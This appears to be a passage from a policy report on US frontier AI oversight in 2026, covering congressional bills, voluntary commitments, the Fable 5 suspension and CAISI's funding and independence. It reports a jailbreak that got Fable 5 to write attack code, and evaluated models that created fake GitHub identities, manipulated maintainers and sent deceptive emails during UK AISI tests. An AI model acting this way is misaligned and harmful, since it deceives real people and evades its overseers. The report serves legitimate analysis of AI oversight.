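Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The broadest proposal for frontier developers is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment on June 4. Much of it would bind companies. DLA Piper's *US Federal* lists reporting duties, compulsory third-party audits, whistleblower protections and possible civil penalties, and says the draft would override certain state AI laws. The draft would also write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

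Many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it (ArentFox Schiff, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*). On July 23 the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill based on it (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill's duties include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They would vary with the developer's size, which partly answers Sacks.

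Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it might cover an unfair loan model but not Tern. Senator Warner's bill, with its safety board inside the Commerce Department, remains blocked in the Senate.

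Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI by December 2. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Democrats and many companies disagree about how far regulation should go. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans said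 the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, but someone who wants guardrails could support any of the four designs.

Obernolte and Trahan want a national standard to replace differing state rules. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Even if Congress settles that dispute, Trump may veto the result. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects a veto and that supporters are unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override it.

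## Do companies join voluntary frameworks and keep to them?

Until Congress passes a law, federal testers generally need a developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model. Most of the leading American developers have made some voluntary commitment. It is harder to tell whether they keep their commitments, because neither they nor the agencies publish much about it.

### Who has joined

The table shows where eight companies stand on four voluntary schemes. The earliest is a set of promises that President Biden's White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Nine more companies had made them by July 2024. Officials presented the framework for testing models before release at the August 2026 briefing.

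| Company | 2023 White House commitments | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | August 2026 briefing | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | None announced | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | None announced | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Not named | Yes |
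| Amazon | Yes | None announced | Not named | No |

Amazon is the most notable absence, since it develops its own models, though it may have attended the August briefing without reporters naming it.

Outsiders can't tell from a signed agreement which models a company handed over, and CAISI doesn't list the unreleased models it has tested, so most of what is public comes from the developers. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before it released the model to some 20 companies on June 26. "Showing" could mean a full test or a few demonstrations.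 Participation since August is even harder to trace, because the White House has kept the framework private.

The biggest gap in participation is among open-weight developers. The August framework appears to leave out their models, and Nolan reports a worry that customers will switch to closed models that look "government-approved". Smaller laboratories have a related complaint, because only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the rules. Nobody seems to have invited these developers, so it would be unfair to count their absence as a refusal.

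Foreign companies have less reason to want an invitation. DeepSeek or Alibaba would have to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, an American spy agency. Developers in friendlier countries might hesitate too, because their own governments could object on grounds of data sovereignty or national security, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out.

These gaps matter more when the participants have only a short lead. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so a capability that officials find in a closed model this winter may be free to download, from a developer outside the scheme, before next winter. If the lead were five years, testing the closed models alone would catch most new dangers early.

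### The 2023 commitments, scored

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises the companies made. They would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and invest in protecting unreleased model weights. They would publish reports on what their systems can and can't do, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to share information about risks, research societal harms, and use AI on big problems such as cancer.

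Some of these promises are almost impossible to break. The promise to do external testing, for example, has no minimum, so a company could meet it by letting one professor test one model for an afternoon.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

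A company that scored zero for weight security may still have excellent security and not disclose it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The study measures how much an outsider could verify, which makes it a fair test of assurance but a poor guide to what companies do. The 16 companies also include Salesforce and Palantir, for which some of the promises matter less than they do for OpenAI.

Those scores are now out of date, and later evidence comes mostly from particular disputes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and people used it for about three weeks before the company published the model's safety report. Critics said the delay broke Google's promise to report publicly on new models, and Google replied that the release was experimental. xAI said it would finish its safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August.

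Some commitments are now legally enforceable in California. Since January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The company still writes its own framework and can write it loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that combine strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. A legal duty to follow a framework doesn't add much if the company can decide after a release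 what the framework meant.

### Who uses NIST's and CISA's guidance

The Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014. In February 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on whether agencies knew how widely it was used. Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors has a lead federal agency. The lead agencies for only three sectors had determined how widely their sector used the framework, by means such as surveys and technical assessments. Agencies for four more sectors had taken first steps to find out, and those for the other nine had taken none.

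Eight years after NIST published its most admired voluntary framework, the government didn't know whether most of the country's infrastructure was using it. The claim that half of American organisations use it began as a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which estimated 30% for 2015 and expected 50% by 2020.

Use of the AI RMF is harder to count because NIST keeps no register of users and does not certify anyone. A company that skimmed the Playbook once and a hospital that did everything Aldergate did could both truthfully say on a survey that they use the framework. A useful survey would ask a specific question, such as whether the organisation has ever withdrawn or restricted a system because of what it found under Measure.

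Sixty-eight software makers signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge in May 2024, and more than 250 had signed by January 2025. Each promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, and fewer of the types of security flaws that engineers have known how to prevent for decades.

But the companies choose how to measure their progress and report it themselves. A firm could claim measurable progress whether its customers' use of a second login step rose from 10% to 12% or to 90%. In January 2025, Ivanti, one of the original signers, had to issue an urgent fix for a buffer overflow, an old and preventable kind of flaw, after attackers had begun exploiting it. This doesn't prove that Ivanti broke the pledge, which asks for fewer such flaws rather than none. To judge whether companies keep the pledge, an outsider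 would need the number of flaws before and after signing, counted the same way for every company.

Making a voluntary scheme mandatory wouldn't necessarily improve weak results. For example, most federal agencies missed the deadline in CISA's binding order on cloud settings.

### How guidance acquires legal force

Voluntary frameworks that attract many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", as Ropes & Gray puts it. This can happen in several ways, some better established than others.

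Most defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow a NIST guideline, Special Publication 800-171, because the Pentagon writes it into their contracts. Contractors score themselves on a scale from 110 down to −203, losing points for each requirement they haven't met. In January 2021 MorseCorp, a Massachusetts company working for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but it waited almost a year to correct the record. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims that it had defrauded the government.

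That case is about cybersecurity, but the same method would work for AI. If the Department of Veterans Affairs required its suppliers to follow the AI RMF, a supplier's false statement about following it could become fraud. MorseCorp's 246-point error also shows the risk of self-assessment, since the company had a contract to protect and nobody was checking. California has begun to certify AI vendors that sell to the state, and Ropes & Gray expects standards like these to shape what other buyers demand.

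Some states reward companies for following NIST guidance. Since January 2026, Texas has banned a few intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so when NIST edits it, the requirements for the defence change without a vote by the Texas legislature. President Trump's instruction to remove certain topics from the AI RMF could therefore have unplanned effects in Texas courts.

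The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, sells insurance for AI agents together with an audit and a standard that draws on the AI RMF. An insurer has a good reason to check a client's work, because it pays if the work is bad. But this market is young, and an insurer will care most about losses it would have to cover. It might closely examine the risk that a chatbot invents refund policies, but barely examine the risk of a biological attack too large to insure.

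Courts can use guidance to judge whether a company was careful enough. For the AI RMF this is still mostly a prediction, but a court has used an older guide in a similar way. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission sued the company for poor security. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument, partly because the commission had published a nonbinding guidebook in 2007 that advised businesses against many of the practices at issue.

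Following the usual practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs at the time didn't carry them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A developer that did only what its five main rivals did could be held liable for the same reason.

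### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

All these routes work slowly and through public rules. In June 2026 the administration used a much faster one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected defenders. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

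Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company tried the same demonstration on eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

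On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let selected defenders use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

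Lutnick's letter of June 30 records three promises by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic didn't keep its promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as "a fragile truce". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the suspension, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check those omissions against the letter.

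### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets its Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The bureau can impose this requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. It has sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China.

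Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, but it is much less clear that Anthropic exports anything when someone in Toronto types a question and reads the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if somebody "releases" the technology to that person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access isn't enough. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau also told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology isn't transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

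Commerce could answer that using a model can become a way of transferring it. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version they run, and the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States still excludes that version. The letter's breadth is also a problem, since the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries but the letter covered every foreign national.

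Commerce probably had a stronger case for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because access to the weights amounts to having the technology. Lawfare called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review found the backing "novel and uncertain". Harvard Law Review's judgement seems better supported for ordinary users.

No court has decided whether the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that it had. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore try the same method again, and the next developer won't know whether it is lawful.

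### How voluntary is the system in practice?

Critics on the free-market right took the suspension as proof that government review of AI models was not voluntary. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute calls it "the mandatory preclearance regime" that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier in EO 14409. R Street's Adam Thierer later called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime", in remarks quoted by Nolan. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks more cautiously how voluntary a review can be after the government has applied export controls to a leading model.

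The suspension was closer to a product recall than to "preclearance", because Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the letter and hadn't needed permission. But a recall can affect later releases much as preclearance would, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's best product off the market in an evening will think carefully before refusing a request.

Within two weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed and described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

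The dates partly support both readings. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials since about late May, before the suspension and the executive order, so fear of an export control letter can't explain why it began to cooperate. The request to restrict the launch came afterwards, when the threat was plain. OpenAI probably shared the model willingly but had less choice about who could use it first.

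Anthropic is an awkward test case for two reasons. First, it had taken part in the voluntary system by giving the government access to Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials suspended the model anyway, which gives other companies little reason to join. Second, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February Trump had told agencies to stop using its models after it refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Officials may therefore have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated Google.

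Since June, "voluntary" has been a poor description of Anthropic's position, because Lutnick can bring back the controls if he decides that the company has broken its commitments. The detailed terms of those commitments are not public, but Anthropic has promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside government testers. Anthropic presents these steps, perhaps sincerely, as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation.

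### What evidence would settle it

A refusal would be the most useful test of whether the scheme is voluntary. Suppose Larkfield declines to submit Petrel, its hacking model, and releases it anyway. If a year passes without any government response, the scheme was voluntary at least for Larkfield. If Commerce sends a letter the following week, the scheme looks compulsory, but officials might have acted because Petrel was dangerous rather than because Larkfield refused. A model with similar hacking scores whose developer accepted the review would provide a comparison. If the government left that model alone, the refusal probably explains the letter.

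Whether companies act on the results is a separate question. The clearest evidence that they don't would be a release despite a bad result, which may already have happened without outsiders knowing, because most results are secret.

CAISI could publish totals without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Suppose it reported that 12 of its first 40 evaluations had found a serious problem and that developers had fixed nine of the 12 before release. Congress would learn that companies had ignored or postponed fixing a quarter of the serious problems, and could ask why. CAISI could also report how often developers refused testing.

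The new Fable 5 classifier is one public example of a developer changing its product after the government objected. But Anthropic made the change while its model was off the market, so the example is weak evidence of what a company does when testers can only make recommendations.

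## Do the agencies have the capacity, independence and openness?

Even with full cooperation from developers, CAISI would have only about $15 million for all its work in 2026. That figure, from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The money has to cover salaries, computing, guidelines and tests of American and Chinese models.

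### Money and staff

Britain spends far more on its equivalent, UK AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The ratios differ mainly because ABC News leaves out the loan. Both imply a British budget of $80–90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, although nearly all the models that matter most to both institutes come from American or Chinese companies.

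Transformer also points out that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests a difference in results, but companies choose what goes into those documents, and CAISI may have reported problems privately. Anthropic does say that CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards.

CAISI is probably limited more by the size of its staff than by their skill. Many people in Washington think it has some of the best technical talent in government, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. But there is a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it can hire. In June 2026, Representative Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

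Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would put CAISI's funding slightly ahead of UK AISI's, but he withdrew this amendment too. According to Transformer, a House rule stops a bill from going above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Even that sum isn't guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

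The rest of NIST has lost staff. It dismissed 73 recently hired or promoted employees in early 2025, and others accepted the administration's offers to resign or retire early. That May, the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, but Congress declined.

CISA lost many more people, falling from about 3,400 employees in January 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year, a drop of nearly 30%. The administration also asked Congress to cut almost $500 million from the agency's budget of roughly $3 billion. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in the government's capacity to oversee AI risks. CISA's planned hiring should help, but a new recruit can't immediately replace someone with ten years' experience of how water companies run their computers.

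### How many models, and how long each one takes

Four developers released six models between June 9 and August 14, 2026: Fable 5, Mythos 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Over 66 days, that is a rate of about 33 a year, not counting models from Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after 34 days. These are calendar times, and outsiders don't know how many people worked on each report or when they started. But if a full evaluation occupies one team for four weeks, evaluating the six summer models would have taken 24 team-weeks, and CAISI would have needed three teams doing nothing else to finish in the roughly nine and a half weeks available.

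If CAISI spent its entire $15 million on 33 models, it would have about $450,000 for each. That is reasonable for running benchmarks and trying jailbreaks, but tight for an uplift study with hundreds of volunteers.

President Trump has shortened the time available for testing. An earlier version of EO 14409 would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, but Trump rejected it in May 2026, just before he was due to sign it. David Sacks called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. That makes companies more likely to volunteer, but it also gives testers less time to find a problem and may leave the developer only days to fix it.

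Testing the newest models also requires people who can keep them under control. In July 2026, Nolan reports, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now building network controls and live monitoring. If this can happen at UK AISI, which is larger than CAISI, then CAISI needs to budget for containment as well as for tests. CAISI has since published a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST's news listings.

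A yearly count of how many models developers offered CAISI, how many it tested before release and how many weeks each test took would be a better measure of its capacity than budget totals, which can't establish whether it has enough. Congress could also arrange a blind trial, in which a developer would secretly train a model to help with one kind of cyberattack, then give it to both CAISI and UK AISI for 30 days. If UK AISI found the hidden skill and CAISI didn't, and this happened with several models, the case for more money would be strong. If both found it, CAISI's small budget would be less worrying.

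### How closely CAISI follows the administration

When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre has since changed its name again, and Obernolte's bill would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

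The changes in CAISI's mission matter more than the changes in its name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, starting with support for the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy. Another was to shape conditions abroad so that people there adopt American AI. The centre's web page also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

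A body that promotes American AI has a reason to play down the technology's faults. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. CAISI has no power to regulate, so a biased finding would do less direct damage, but its findings are valuable only if people believe them. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because Commerce exists to help business grow. The Department of Energy is one candidate, but its supercomputing agreement with AI companies might also create a conflict.

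CAISI's leaders have come and gone quickly. The AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, Axios reported. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the White House's dislike of Anthropic. It was legitimate to ask whether a recent Anthropic employee should lead tests of its models and its rivals', but officials presumably knew where he had worked when they hired him. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

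By then the White House was also becoming more involved in CAISI's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan from October for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

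Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass technology companies. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money. The Fable 5 affair in June gives the second view some support, because it suggests that even independent testing may make no difference if decision-makers don't consult the testers. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that officials briefed Fall on its capabilities, but that this had little influence on the decision. Advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders debated the decision instead.

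The British example suggests closeness to politicians isn't the main danger. UK AISI sits inside a government department, and it too dropped "Safety" from its name, replacing it with "Security" in early 2025. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Yet developers publish its unwelcome findings about their best models, which gives outsiders some reason to trust it.

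CAISI has not faced a comparable test. To its credit, it published results on Chinese models that fitted poorly with Lutnick's claims of American dominance, but a report on a Chinese company rarely threatens anyone close to the White House. The most informative case would be an unflattering evaluation of a major American model, especially one from a company on good terms with the president. If CAISI found something serious and published it on schedule, and its director still had the job six months later, there would be much less reason to worry about political control. The Commerce Department's inspector general could also compare CAISI's drafts with the final versions and list every change that a political appointee requested.

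### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Under EO 14409, the NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold for a covered frontier model and makes the final decision on which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors.

Suppose the classified test has 200 hacking tasks and the threshold is 120. Petrel, Larkfield's hacking model, completes 122, but a faulty marking program rejects ten correct answers, so its recorded score is 112. The NSA's director decides that Petrel doesn't count as covered, and banks and power companies lose their chance of early access. Larkfield could spot the mistake if it saw the marked answers, but the order doesn't entitle it to see them. A director who wanted to include Petrel could also lower the threshold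 to 110 after seeing the score, and outsiders couldn't tell this from an honest decision.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, made the same complaint on the day Trump signed the order, writing that "You can't decline the label".

Agencies often both set a standard and apply it. The FDA does this for drugs, and few people want a second agency to approve them. But the FDA publishes its standards, explains its decisions to the company and has an appeals process. The NSA's double role is a problem mostly because the test is secret and the order offers no appeal. Fixing either would help, even if the director kept both jobs.

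The Federation instead proposes that the Defense Department choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are private organisations, many of them non-profit, that work for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

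In Petrel's case, Lincoln Laboratory might run the tests, notice the faulty marking program and send the NSA a corrected score, but the NSA's director would still make the decision. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, where an outside assessor examines a cloud service and federal officials authorise it.

If the extra step took six specialists three weeks per model, at $10,000 per person per week, it would cost $180,000 per model. Thirty assessments would cost $5.4 million, more than half of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. That seems right, since the sum is small for the Defense Department. But three weeks is most of a 30-day review, so the assessor would probably have to work alongside the government's testers rather than after them.

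These centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four centres, and the Center for Communications and Computing works mainly for the NSA. An assessor that relies on the NSA for next year's work might hesitate to say that the agency's test is bad. Congress could reduce this problem by letting another body, such as NIST, choose the assessor and receive a copy of its report.

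Retesting a sample of past decisions would show how much this matters. Experts with security clearances and no ties to the NSA could repeat the tests on ten models that the agency has already judged and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement on all ten would suggest that the present system works well enough. Even two or three disagreements would be a good reason to add an assessor, since a single wrong decision could leave a dangerous model outside the process.

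### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put EO 14409 into effect. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes their account. CAISI would keep testing models internally. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

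Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios in a June 30 letter to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepts that the NSA should have a central role in security, but argues that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

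CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September, and NIST published the centre's draft guideline on uplift in November, so any complete halt in publishing was short. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote on November 8 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

CAISI published more often after the reported pause than before it. It released reports on three Chinese models in the eight months before June 9 and on three more in the hundred days after. Officials may have lifted the pause, or never meant it to cover Chinese models. The pause may have mainly affected reports on American models, and outsiders can't tell how many of those CAISI would otherwise have released.

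The testing framework remains secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued federal agencies for information about it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The group reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

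### Secret tests and published criteria

There are good reasons to keep some tests and reports secret, besides stopping developers from training on the questions. Publishing a test built around a real, unpatched flaw in a power grid would reveal the flaw to attackers. A detailed report on an unreleased model could help a foreign intelligence service decide which company to steal from. Budd, who wants more published, acknowledges the risk that adversaries will steal American technology or poison a model's training data.

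But these reasons don't apply equally to everything the government has withheld.

| What officials could publish | Main risk | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | Developers train on them, and attackers get ideas | Researchers who could find faulty questions |
| The skills tested and the scoring method | Small, if the description is general | Developers who want to run similar tests first |
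| The threshold | A developer aims just below it | Smaller laboratories planning a release |
| Results before the developer has fixed the problems | Attackers use the same weaknesses | Buyers, who would get an early warning |
| Results some months later | Much smaller | Anyone checking whether the developer acted |
| The criteria for trusted partners | Hardly any | Hospitals, banks and utilities that want access |

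In its AI Technology Evaluation, NIST already hides the test data but tells developers the tasks. The first three involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The NSA could similarly announce, for example, that it tests whether a model can find unknown flaws and break into a simulated network, without describing the network.

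The threshold is the hardest item in the table. Keeping it secret stops companies from training models to score just under it, but burdens smaller laboratories most, since only a handful of companies heard officials explain the rules. Google can ask an official it met at a White House briefing, while a laboratory with 40 employees and eight months of cash may not know whom to call and can't tell investors which month its next model will launch. Officials could keep the exact score secret but publish a rough guide, such as a list of older models that would fall above and below it.

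Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objects that the framework can't protect the public "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Representative Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the system, so that people can see and question it. But a civilian agency can also keep secrets, as CAISI does, so moving the work to one wouldn't make the system open without a duty to publish.

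The case for openness is clearest in the choice of trusted partners. The Federation wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what a partner does. NIST might require that a partner run a service many people depend on, have staff who can fix the flaws a model finds, and store the model securely. Aldergate could see from such a list that it would have to hire those staff to qualify. Without criteria, a company that gets early access to Petrel can't show that it deserved access, and one that doesn't may suspect favouritism.

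The administration could settle part of the argument by releasing the August framework with any sensitive passages removed. The security explanation would look sound if the missing passages were mostly test details, but like an excuse if they were mostly definitions and procedures. CAISI could answer the remaining doubts by listing every evaluation it completes, with a date by which it will publish the results or explain why it won't.

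### Evaluators inside the companies

Private testers could do some of this work from inside the companies. Suppose Larkfield gave three people from an outside testing firm desks, staff accounts and access to its internal messages. They could watch Petrel during training, well ahead of a review that starts a month before launch. Evaluators with that access at OpenAI might have spotted the agents' notes that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

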